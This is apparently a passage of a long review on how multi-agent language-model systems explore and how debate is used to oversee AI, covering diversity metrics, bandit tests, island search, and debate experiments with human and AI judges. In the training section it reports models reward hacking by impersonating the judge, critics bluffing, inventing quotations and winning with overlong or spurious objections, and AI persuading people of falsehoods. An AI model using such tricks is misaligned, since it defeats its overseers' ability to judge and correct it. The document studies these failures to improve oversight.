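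The copying rates overstate imitation somewhat, since agents that have all reached the same peak and stay there count as copying each other. But the language models seem to have been less selective about what they copied. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.87 to 0.90 among Bayesian agents, 0.69 among people, 0.42 among language models with random starts and 0.25 among the default ones. He and colleagues think the models tended to move to where their neighbours were, with too little regard for how well the neighbours had scored.

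These results come from one model, one prompt and one task. The scores in this game are exact, so a group can settle on a lower peak too soon but can't fall into Zollman's trap. Every agent always had three neighbours, so the experiment didn't test whether reading one neighbour instead of fifteen would keep a group searching for longer.

### Are more varied ideas better ideas?

Some searches, such as the search for a research idea, have no score. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discuss a topic in machine learning and then write one research proposal. Each setting covered 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic.

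Their main measure is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. A program converts each of *n* proposals into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes the similarity of every pair. These similarities form a table *K*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1, the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

For two proposals with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two identical proposals score 1, two with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4, and two unrelated ones score 2. Five doctoral students compared pairs of proposal sets and chose the more diverse set in each pair. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87 percent of cases.

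The paper's abstract attributes premature convergence to dense communication, but its most controlled comparison suggests the opposite. In one format, all three agents saw the whole conversation. In the other, they wrote their first contributions without seeing each other's, and then began to discuss. Blind writing produced more variety early in the discussion, but the finished proposals were less varied on all 20 topics, with an average score of 2.67 compared with 3.13 under full visibility. The prompts cast these agents as senior researchers. When the prompts cast them as first-year doctoral students, the two formats hardly differed. GPT-5.1 also scored lower with blind writing than with full visibility (2.53 compared with 2.82), although both scored higher than the paper's standard discussion format (1.66). The two formats also differ in who speaks in which round, so visibility may not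 be the cause.

These scores also don't measure transient diversity, because they compare proposals from discussions that had no contact with each other. A low score means that different groups arrive at similar ideas, which can happen even if the members of each group disagree for a long time. Within a single discussion, the contributions grew more varied from round to round.

A similar problem affects the result on group size. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the average score from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and report that this ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which they take as a sign of wasted effort. But each discussion produces one proposal regardless of the number of agents, so the ratio would have fallen to 0.44 if the four extra agents had added nothing to the score.

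Mixing models had a clearer benefit. Groups of doctoral-student agents scored 3.40 when they combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and about 2.75 on the same topics when they ran only DeepSeek-V3.

Assigned roles also affected how varied the proposals were. With all topics pooled, groups of models playing junior researchers scored 8.08 for variety, and groups playing senior experts from different fields scored 4.65. A DeepSeek-V3 judge rated 60 proposals from each kind of group and gave the experts' proposals higher average scores out of 10 for overall quality (8.50 to 7.88) and novelty (8.02 to 6.48). The juniors' proposals scored higher only on how workable they were (7.95 to 6.42).

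A varied set of proposals could still be worth having, because a search needs one excellent idea more than a good average. But the quality ratings of the experts' proposals were also slightly more spread out, which suggests that their best proposals rated higher too. These ratings are weak evidence, because the model that wrote the proposals also judged them and nobody carried out the research. Still, they are a reason not to treat variety as a substitute for quality.

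### Can a language model explore on its own?

Bandit problems are the closest match to Zollman's model, whose agents always choose the option that currently looks best. Whether language models would need a sparse network depends partly on how much they explore unprompted.

Early language models explored badly. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a choice between five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. With a basic prompt, in more than 60 percent of its 500-round runs, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never chose it again.

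A program that never explores fails in the same way. Suppose it tries each button once and from then on always presses the one with the highest average so far. If the best button fails on its first try and at least one other succeeds, the best button's average stays at zero while the other's remains above zero, so the program never returns to it. The chance of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35 percent.

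Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt in the study worked well. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and that button's average result. It did about as well as a standard bandit algorithm, but failed without the summary. Other combinations failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settling on the best.

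Later models did better on simple versions of the problem. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models could pick the best option from past data in small problems but got worse as the problems grew. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, outperformed the others. Models were also good at suggesting a few promising options from a very large set for an ordinary bandit algorithm to test. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes another 2025 comparison, in which reasoning made models behave more like people on simple bandit problems, but they still struggled to explore purposefully in more complex settings.

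The most recent evidence comes from a task that is more like laboratory work than choosing among a row of buttons. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave single agents a budget of 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, all four-letter strings. An agent could spend each measurement on a new candidate or on re-testing an old one. The noise was about 7 percent of a candidate's true value, so a candidate worth 7.6 measures higher than one worth 8.0 about 31 percent of the time after one measurement each, and about 16 percent of the time after averaging four of each.

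The table shows results on an artificial landscape and on GB1, a set of real protein measurements with the names scrambled so that models could not recall the answer. The best possible candidate has a value of 8.76 on both. The simple rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The researchers chose that number after the runs to suit each landscape, an advantage the models didn't have.

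| Agent | Re-tests, artificial | Value of final pick, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick, GB1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

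Every model did a little worse than the simple rule on the artificial landscape. They all started from a candidate that scored 6.87 and improved on it by 75 to 89 percent as much as the rule did. The gaps are far larger on GB1, where GPT-6.1 Sol finished slightly ahead of the rule, though this lead could be due to chance.

The models failed for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 kept re-testing the same few candidates, trying an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different ones in a whole GB1 campaign. A summary of past readings, which GPT-4 had needed in 2024, barely changed how often they repeated tests. A list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing and closed most of their gap to the simple rule on GB1. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule on the artificial landscape but often chose a winner because of one lucky reading. Re-testing its leading candidates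 in the last round would have recovered only about a quarter of that loss.

These differences could affect how best to connect a group. An agent that has run out of candidates could benefit from seeing what others have tried, much as it benefits from the list, so more links might help it. An agent that trusts single readings could pass a misleading one to everyone, so fewer links might limit the harm. Karim and Keon tested agents one at a time, so these effects on groups are predictions. A direct test of the Zollman effect would run the same agents on the same noisy task in a cycle and in a complete network, then compare their final choices.

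### Do islands help program search?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two program-search systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to write new versions of existing programs. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and a selection rule decides which programs the model sees next. Designers of such systems often divide the programs into separate groups, called islands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system in which the islands evolve separately and periodically exchange their best programs along a fixed pattern of links. This structure resembles the clusters with a few outside links that did best in Jonard and colleagues' simulations of large groups.

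The largest independent comparison gives islands little support. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search procedures with four models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million generated programs. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Their baseline was a greedy search that always modified the best program found so far. They then added the parts of OpenEvolve (an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve) step by step, with islands last.

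The complete OpenEvolve procedure ranked lowest. It won on a majority of the 12 pairings of model and problem in only 3 percent of repeated comparisons with the baseline. The highest-ranked procedure won a majority in 91 percent, with one small change: it picked a random earlier program in a fifth of the steps. Its advantage was no longer significant after a correction for the number of procedures tested.

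This result doesn't show whether islands help on their own, because Gupta and colleagues added them together with other parts and never removed them alone. Dividing a fixed budget among islands also leaves less for each. The baseline already had some separation, since they judged each procedure by the best of five independent runs, which are in effect five islands that never exchange anything. The comparison therefore shows that the full OpenEvolve system adds little to starting again several times.

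*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) tested its system without islands and found that they help. The system invents new input variables for predictive models. It gives each island a different family of transformations and moves programs between islands when one stops improving. Of ten altered versions, the one with a single undivided population lost the most performance, as its search narrowed to the dominant kinds of transformation. Exchanging programs at fixed intervals also did worse than waiting until an island was stuck, and choosing the source island at random did worse still. But removing the islands also removed the exchange rules, and the system's developers ran the test themselves.

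The best number of islands seems to depend on the problem. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that creates islands as needed. On circle packing, a version of the system with two fixed islands scored 2.619 and one with five scored 2.589. On a signal-processing problem, five islands scored higher than two (0.609 versus 0.551), but scores on that problem varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

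Some systems have too few islands for their network to matter. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts a persistent agent in charge of each island and lets it run its own experiments between official evaluations. The islands exchange their best programs around a ring, but with only three islands, the ring is also the complete network. The main comparison removed the agents' experiments and kept the exchange. Agents that could experiment found better programs, which supports letting agents gather their own evidence, but the comparison did not test how far to separate them.

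Another part of Gupta and colleagues' work comes closer to testing transient diversity. They simulated a policy that starts 12 runs with different search procedures and keeps the best five after a quarter of a full run, the best two at the halfway point and the best one at three-quarters. This takes as much computation as five complete runs. The policy averaged 85.8 percent of the target score, compared with 84.5 for five different procedures run to the end and 84.4 for five runs of the greedy baseline. It keeps rival approaches going long enough for the evaluator to score them, then commits to one. The gain is small, but it came from separate runs that exchanged nothing. The timing of the cuts preserved diversity temporarily, as a sparse network does in Zollman's model.

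The policy works because a run's score at the halfway point helps predict its final score, with a correlation of at least 0.65 in all 12 pairings. After a tenth of the run, the correlation was between 0 and 0.47, so cutting runs that early would often have discarded the eventual winner.

### Research agents that share everything

Unlike island systems, some recent systems let every agent read all the others' work. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives several long-running agents a shared folder containing all earlier attempts and their scores, notes on what the agents have learned, and reusable tools. Each agent works in its own workspace and decides what to read. If an agent stops improving for several rounds, the system prompts it to consider a different approach. Although the agents have full access to each other's results, other parts of the design are meant to keep them from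 all doing the same thing.

The researchers tested the system on a problem from Anthropic in which the goal is to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. Using Claude Opus 4.6, one agent reached 1,350 and four agents sharing a folder reached 1,103. But the four agents submitted 596 attempts for evaluation, while the single agent submitted 56. The extra attempts could explain much of the improvement, so these figures don't isolate the value of sharing. The more informative comparison is with four agents that work alone, submit the same total number of attempts and keep the best result.

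An intermediate design would let agents share their findings only after each has pursued its own approach for a while. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with intermittent contact among people gives this idea some support. For research agents, the best time to share probably depends on how many resources each experiment takes and how noisy its results are. If an agent hides a failed attempt that took hours of computing, the others may repeat it. But sharing a failure at once may end work on a good idea if the attempt failed by bad luck. Reporting how many times an agent ran the experiment, and how much the results varied, would help the others distinguish bad luck from a bad idea without cutting any links.

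## What changes when debate is used to oversee an AI system?

An oversight debate ends with a judge's decision, so the debaters never have to agree. They argue opposite sides for as long as the rules require, so the designer doesn't need to worry that they will converge too early. But the two debaters may still know the same things and make the same mistakes, and the judge may pick the wrong side.

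### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't check directly. In the simplest version, two copies of a system compete:

1. Both read the question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and judges which debater gave the most useful true information.
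4. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and training makes the system better at winning.

Once trained, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. The hope is that it will have learned to tell the truth because truthful answers win debates. This depends on the paper's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose a company made 1,024 payments last year and Alice gives a false total. The judge has time to look up only one payment. Bob, who knows all of them, asks Alice for the totals of the first and second halves of the list. If these add up to her false total, at least one of them must also be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, her false claim is about a single payment, which the judge looks up. Alice has to keep all her figures consistent, while Bob only has to find one false figure at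 each step. If her original total is right, he has no false figure to find. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

In principle, debate can settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone. If *H* is the judge's verdict on a question *q*, a debate of two statements tests whether Alice has a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

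Adding statements to a debate can let the judge decide harder problems. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can check proposed solutions to problems in a class called NP. With perfect players and enough statements, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and trained systems don't play perfectly.

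They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of images. The liar had to name a false digit in advance but could use whichever one worked best. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's success fell to 74.4 percent, so holding the liar to one digit accounted for much of the benefit.

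### Two positions, but perhaps only one mind

In Du and colleagues' multi-agent debate, an agent should switch answers when it reads a better one. In an oversight debate, a debater assigned to defend 26 in the egg problem loses if it concedes, so it has reason to keep looking for the best case for 26. Two answers remain until the judge decides, and the judge's opinion, rather than the debaters', has to settle. Irving and colleagues say the method isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate.

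In the original game, both debaters may choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage because nobody then has to defend a falsehood. Most later experiments assign opposing answers so that the judge always has two answers to choose between.

Reward can keep a model disagreeing even when it is instructed to agree with correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told a critic to confirm correct solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise only real flaws, but rewarded it whenever the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded early in training and rarely did so by the end. The judge can then learn almost nothing from the fact that the critic objects, and only the content of the objection can help.

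The rules can guarantee two positions without ensuring that the debaters have different knowledge. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The easiest way to achieve this is to use the same model for both, but copies of a model tend to be wrong on the same questions, so both sides are likely to miss the same flaw.

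### What a second side adds

A judge might learn as much from one well-informed adviser as from a debate. To test this, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a comparison called consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The experimenters assign a single adviser an answer to argue for, and the judge questions the adviser. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50 percent of the time.

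Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the most encouraging early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments and any quotations that a program had verified. Transcripts of debates and of consultancies, in which the judge hears one adviser, had the same 900-word limit, so debate did not give the judge more to read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent without help.

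The second debater helped because it presented evidence that the first left out. When human judges with a single adviser chose the wrong answer, it was usually because they failed to get the key quotations from an adviser defending that answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues, where human advisers obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, judges most often made mistakes because the debater with the right answer argued it poorly, often by choosing weak quotations.

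Oversight debate comes closest to Zollman's original argument here. In his model, nobody produces evidence about a treatment that nobody favours, much as the judge in Khan and colleagues' task gets little evidence for an answer that nobody defends. Giving every claim an opponent keeps evidence coming in both cases. The comparison is limited because the debaters have the whole story from the start and no unlucky result can mislead them, so only the judge's evidence depends on who is arguing.

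If that is how debate helps, it should help less when the judge can see all the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They tested AI judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate beat a single assigned adviser throughout. When the experimenters hid a text from the judges, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help, but judges who could read the text did better still. On text questions with nothing hidden, one of the two mid-strength judges gained a little from debate and the other showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did better without debate, and so did a judge running the same model as the debaters.

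The assigned adviser is an easy comparison for debate to beat, because nobody would normally tell an adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time. The same experiments therefore also included cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent was present, they trusted correct choices a little less but caught far more of the wrong ones. That is probably a good trade for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

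### Tests with stronger models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half the people in each to start with a false belief about the topic. The table compares their main results with those of Khan and colleagues. For Khan and colleagues, "without help" means judges who saw only the question and the two answers. For Carro, Mester and colleagues, it means the same judges before they read anything.

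| Judges | Format | Right without help | Right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, Khan and colleagues | Debate | 60% | 88% |
| People, Khan and colleagues | Single adviser | 60% | 78% |
| AI judges, Khan and colleagues | Debate | 48% | 76% |
| AI judges, Khan and colleagues | Single adviser | 48% | 54% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
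| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Carro and colleagues | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 judges answering correctly after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing. Because the judges started below 50 percent, guessing after the debate would also have raised their score, and that could account for almost nine of the 16 points gained. The nine-point difference between the final scores after a debate and after a single adviser could also be due to chance in groups of this size. Still, the gain after debate was statistically significant, and people who heard one adviser showed no gain.

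GPT-5.2 was the only AI judge in the table that improved. The AI judges had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers from training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the difference in results between hidden and visible texts.

A debater can also give the judge something new by pointing out a flaw the judge would have missed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with no information hidden. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic running the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a setup in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

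The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. For example, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

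On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second independent adviser, but the results still fell short of debate. The extra model apparently has to test the first one's answer, not just offer its own. Where debate worked, however, the judge was almost exactly as accurate as the critic. That is good if the critic is honest but worrying if it isn't, because a judge that simply adopted a dishonest critic's verdicts would provide no oversight.

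### Does it survive training?

All of those experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to do so, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without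 a critic and training on the correct answers. Keeping the judge reliable for longer matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because on questions without known answers nobody could see accuracy start to fall and know when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. In early runs the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections even as the solutions became more accurate.

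### Arguments that neither side can untangle

In the payments example, Bob always knows which half of the list is wrong, but in a harder case he may not. Alice might break a problem into 100 parts and answer each one, so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater could find it with any feasible amount of computation. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If Bob has to name the faulty part, he can only guess, with a one in a hundred chance of being right. When he guesses wrong, Alice wins with a false conclusion because it was harder to refute than to argue for.

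Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is right instead of having to find the mistake. In this example, he can give each of the 100 parts a probability of 99 percent. That implies one mistake on average, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, even though Bob can't say where it fails.

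Alice can't easily exploit Bob's vagueness, because she can't tell which part is faulty either. If she defends a part by breaking it down in the same obscure way, Bob's estimate for it will be off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of parts. With 100 parts, that is one in 10,000. The protocol also gives rewards in every round, so the outcome doesn't depend on a single guess.

Both the problem and this answer are mathematical, and the answer applies to debaters with precisely defined limits on what they can compute. The experiments with human and AI judges all used simpler formats, so they provide no evidence on whether real models would learn to give honest probabilities.

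### Falsehoods that persuade

A judge may also believe the wrong side because it argues better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people talked to a language model about a question they were unsure of, it persuaded them equally well of true and false answers. False claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, the truth had a smaller advantage with AI persuaders than with human ones. This is a serious problem for any method that relies on the truth being more convincing, because an overseer who needs a debate is usually unsure of the answer.

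But those conversations had no opponent to point out the falsehood, and an opponent can make a large difference. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became less accurate when a single adviser used this method but more accurate when both debaters did, because the debater with the right answer gained more from it than the other.

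That reversal is the best evidence for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it comes from a task with verified quotations, where debaters could not invent passages. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debaters were also more persuasive when they had the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their skill. The critics who won by writing at length or making up quotations were learning to persuade without being right. The claim probably holds where the judge can check the disputed point, but is doubtful otherwise.

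### Mistakes that everyone shares

Debate cannot reveal a flaw that neither debater notices. If two copies of a model choose their own answers to the egg problem and both overlook the muffins, both will answer 26 and the judge will hear no objection. Assigning one copy to defend 18 ensures that the right answer is defended, but that copy may still be unable to explain why it is right.

The correlation *r* between models' errors gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. Suppose a proposer is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and its critic has the same error rate. If their errors were independent, the critic would also be wrong on 4 of those 20. At the correlation of 0.42 that Chen measured between different models of similar accuracy, this rises to about 11. At the 0.80 he found between repeated samples from one model, it rises to about 17, so the critic would have avoided only about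 three of the proposer's mistakes.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems alone but judged 76 to 91 percent of proposed solutions correctly. A copy can therefore catch some mistakes it would have made itself, which may be why critics running the same model as the proposer helped at all. The advantage will presumably be smallest for errors that come from a false belief, since a critic with the same belief won't recognize the error.

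The judge may share the mistake too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how judges treat models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity builds on a simpler one:

*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time, independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of questions. If they agree on 84 percent, *k* is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models prefer the same wrong options and how strongly they prefer them.

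In one study, nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this arises because more accurate models also resemble the judges more. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

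A judge that marks from its own knowledge will accept the mistakes it would have made itself, so choosing a judge other than the debaters' own model may not be enough. The problem may also grow as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found much the same with other leaderboards.

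Differences between overseer and student can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after accounting for the gap in accuracy between them.

These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues did not test debates. A good argument might lead a judge to notice an error that it would have accepted in a bare answer. The evidence on how similarity affects debates is only suggestive. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges found GPT-3.5 less persuasive than its abilities would suggest, and suspected that the judges favored models from their own family. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5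 helped GPT-5.2 as a judge but seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, though the two judges also differed in other ways. Elasky and colleagues always paired debaters with a judge from the same developer, as did the 2026 training study, so neither shows what a judge from another developer would add.

### Which links matter

Two debaters have only one link between them, so there is no network to make sparser. The nearest equivalent is to let each side speak once, without answering the other. This seems to make very little difference to the judges' decisions. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and whether the debaters spoke in turn or at the same time made no significant difference. In the pairings where a critic helped, Elasky and colleagues' judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases.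 Khan and colleagues' human judges also did no better when they could question the debaters.

The exception is a 2026 training experiment in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. Letting the proposer answer the critic kept this judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate. The extra speech didn't help with the normal judge, so longer exchanges may be useful mainly to judges that can't check a criticism themselves. The benefit doesn't come from delaying agreement in either case, since the debaters were never going to agree.

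The case for limiting communication applies more directly to the judges. Judges who discuss a transcript pool opinions on fixed evidence, and they can conform to each other like the agents in an ordinary debate. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers three times as often as those in the majority. Keeping judges apart prevents this conformity, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they already share. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

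The choice of debaters probably matters more than the number of rounds. A critic helps when it can find something the judge would miss, and a different model is more likely to do that than another copy of the proposer. But a different model may also be weaker, and could then lose while arguing for the correct answer. An informative test would compare a copy of the proposer with an equally accurate critic from another developer, using the same judge and questions.

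## How should an oversight debate be arranged so that disagreement lasts long enough?

The two debaters argue assigned sides until the end, so a designer mainly has to protect disagreement among the judges. The best-supported precaution is to record each judge's verdict before the judges see one another's. Tests of judging panels also support using different models as judges and not requiring them to agree. Advice about hiding verdicts, limiting discussion and handling dissenters is less certain, because it comes mostly from debates in which models solve problems or exchange opinions.

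### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Suppose five judges read a debate between two answers, and each judge is right 70 percent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If one judge announces a verdict and the other four copy it, the panel is right only when the first judge is right, which is 70 percent of the time. The table shows how much evidence each final vote count provides.

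| Final count | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–2, independent judges | 44% | 70% |
| 4–1, independent judges | 39% | 93% |
| 5–0, independent judges | 17% | 99% |
| 5–0, four judges copy the first | 100% | 70% |

A copied unanimous verdict is worth no more than a 3–2 split between independent judges. Someone who sees only the final count can't tell the two kinds of unanimity apart. If one panel in five copies, a unanimous verdict is right with probability

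(0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.168) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1705) ≈ 0.82.

A 4–1 split could only have come from an independent panel, so the majority is right 93 percent of the time, and the one dissenting vote makes it more believable.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* develops a related theory about human courts. Someone who wants a particular verdict may force the judges to agree, and the best defence is to refuse to convict on a consensus. A debater that had learned to exploit a weakness shared by all the judges would produce the same suspicious unanimity. But judges also agree on easy questions, so an ordinary panel needs a way to find out why its judges agree.

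The simplest check is to compare the judges' verdicts before and after they see each other's. If the count goes from 3–2 to 5–0, the designer should still treat it as 3–2 unless the judges who switched can point to something they had missed. Carro and colleagues recorded both sets of verdicts from 127 people, who judged a debate alone and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. After the discussion, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, so accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 percent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a scale of 100.

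Hao and colleagues found that models often change their answers without any contact. When the judges are AI models, the designer should therefore also run the same judges twice in isolation, and attribute to discussion only the changes beyond those that occur in isolation.

### Choosing debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues' oversight debates suggest choosing a critic that can find errors the judge would miss. Using a model from another developer is a plausible way to do this, but the evidence for it comes from models answering questions individually rather than in debate.

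The judges should also differ from the debaters, since models tend to give higher marks to models like themselves. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of how safely chatbots handle psychological problems, one of the three judges scored answers from its own model family 0.99 points higher.

Copies of one model make a poor panel because they tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models as judges on LLMBar, which involves comparing two responses to an instruction. The errors of repeated Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five of their verdicts are worth barely more than one independent vote. Judges from different model families also made correlated errors when they used the same prompt.

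The prompt itself may cause shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases in which a cheaper decision model had been confidently wrong. The models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. One explanation is that the wording of the scoring rule leads any model that reads it to the same answer. Rewording the rule for the whole panel probably won't fix this, since Kohli's nine judges stayed at about two effective votes with three different prompts. Giving each judge different instructions might help more.

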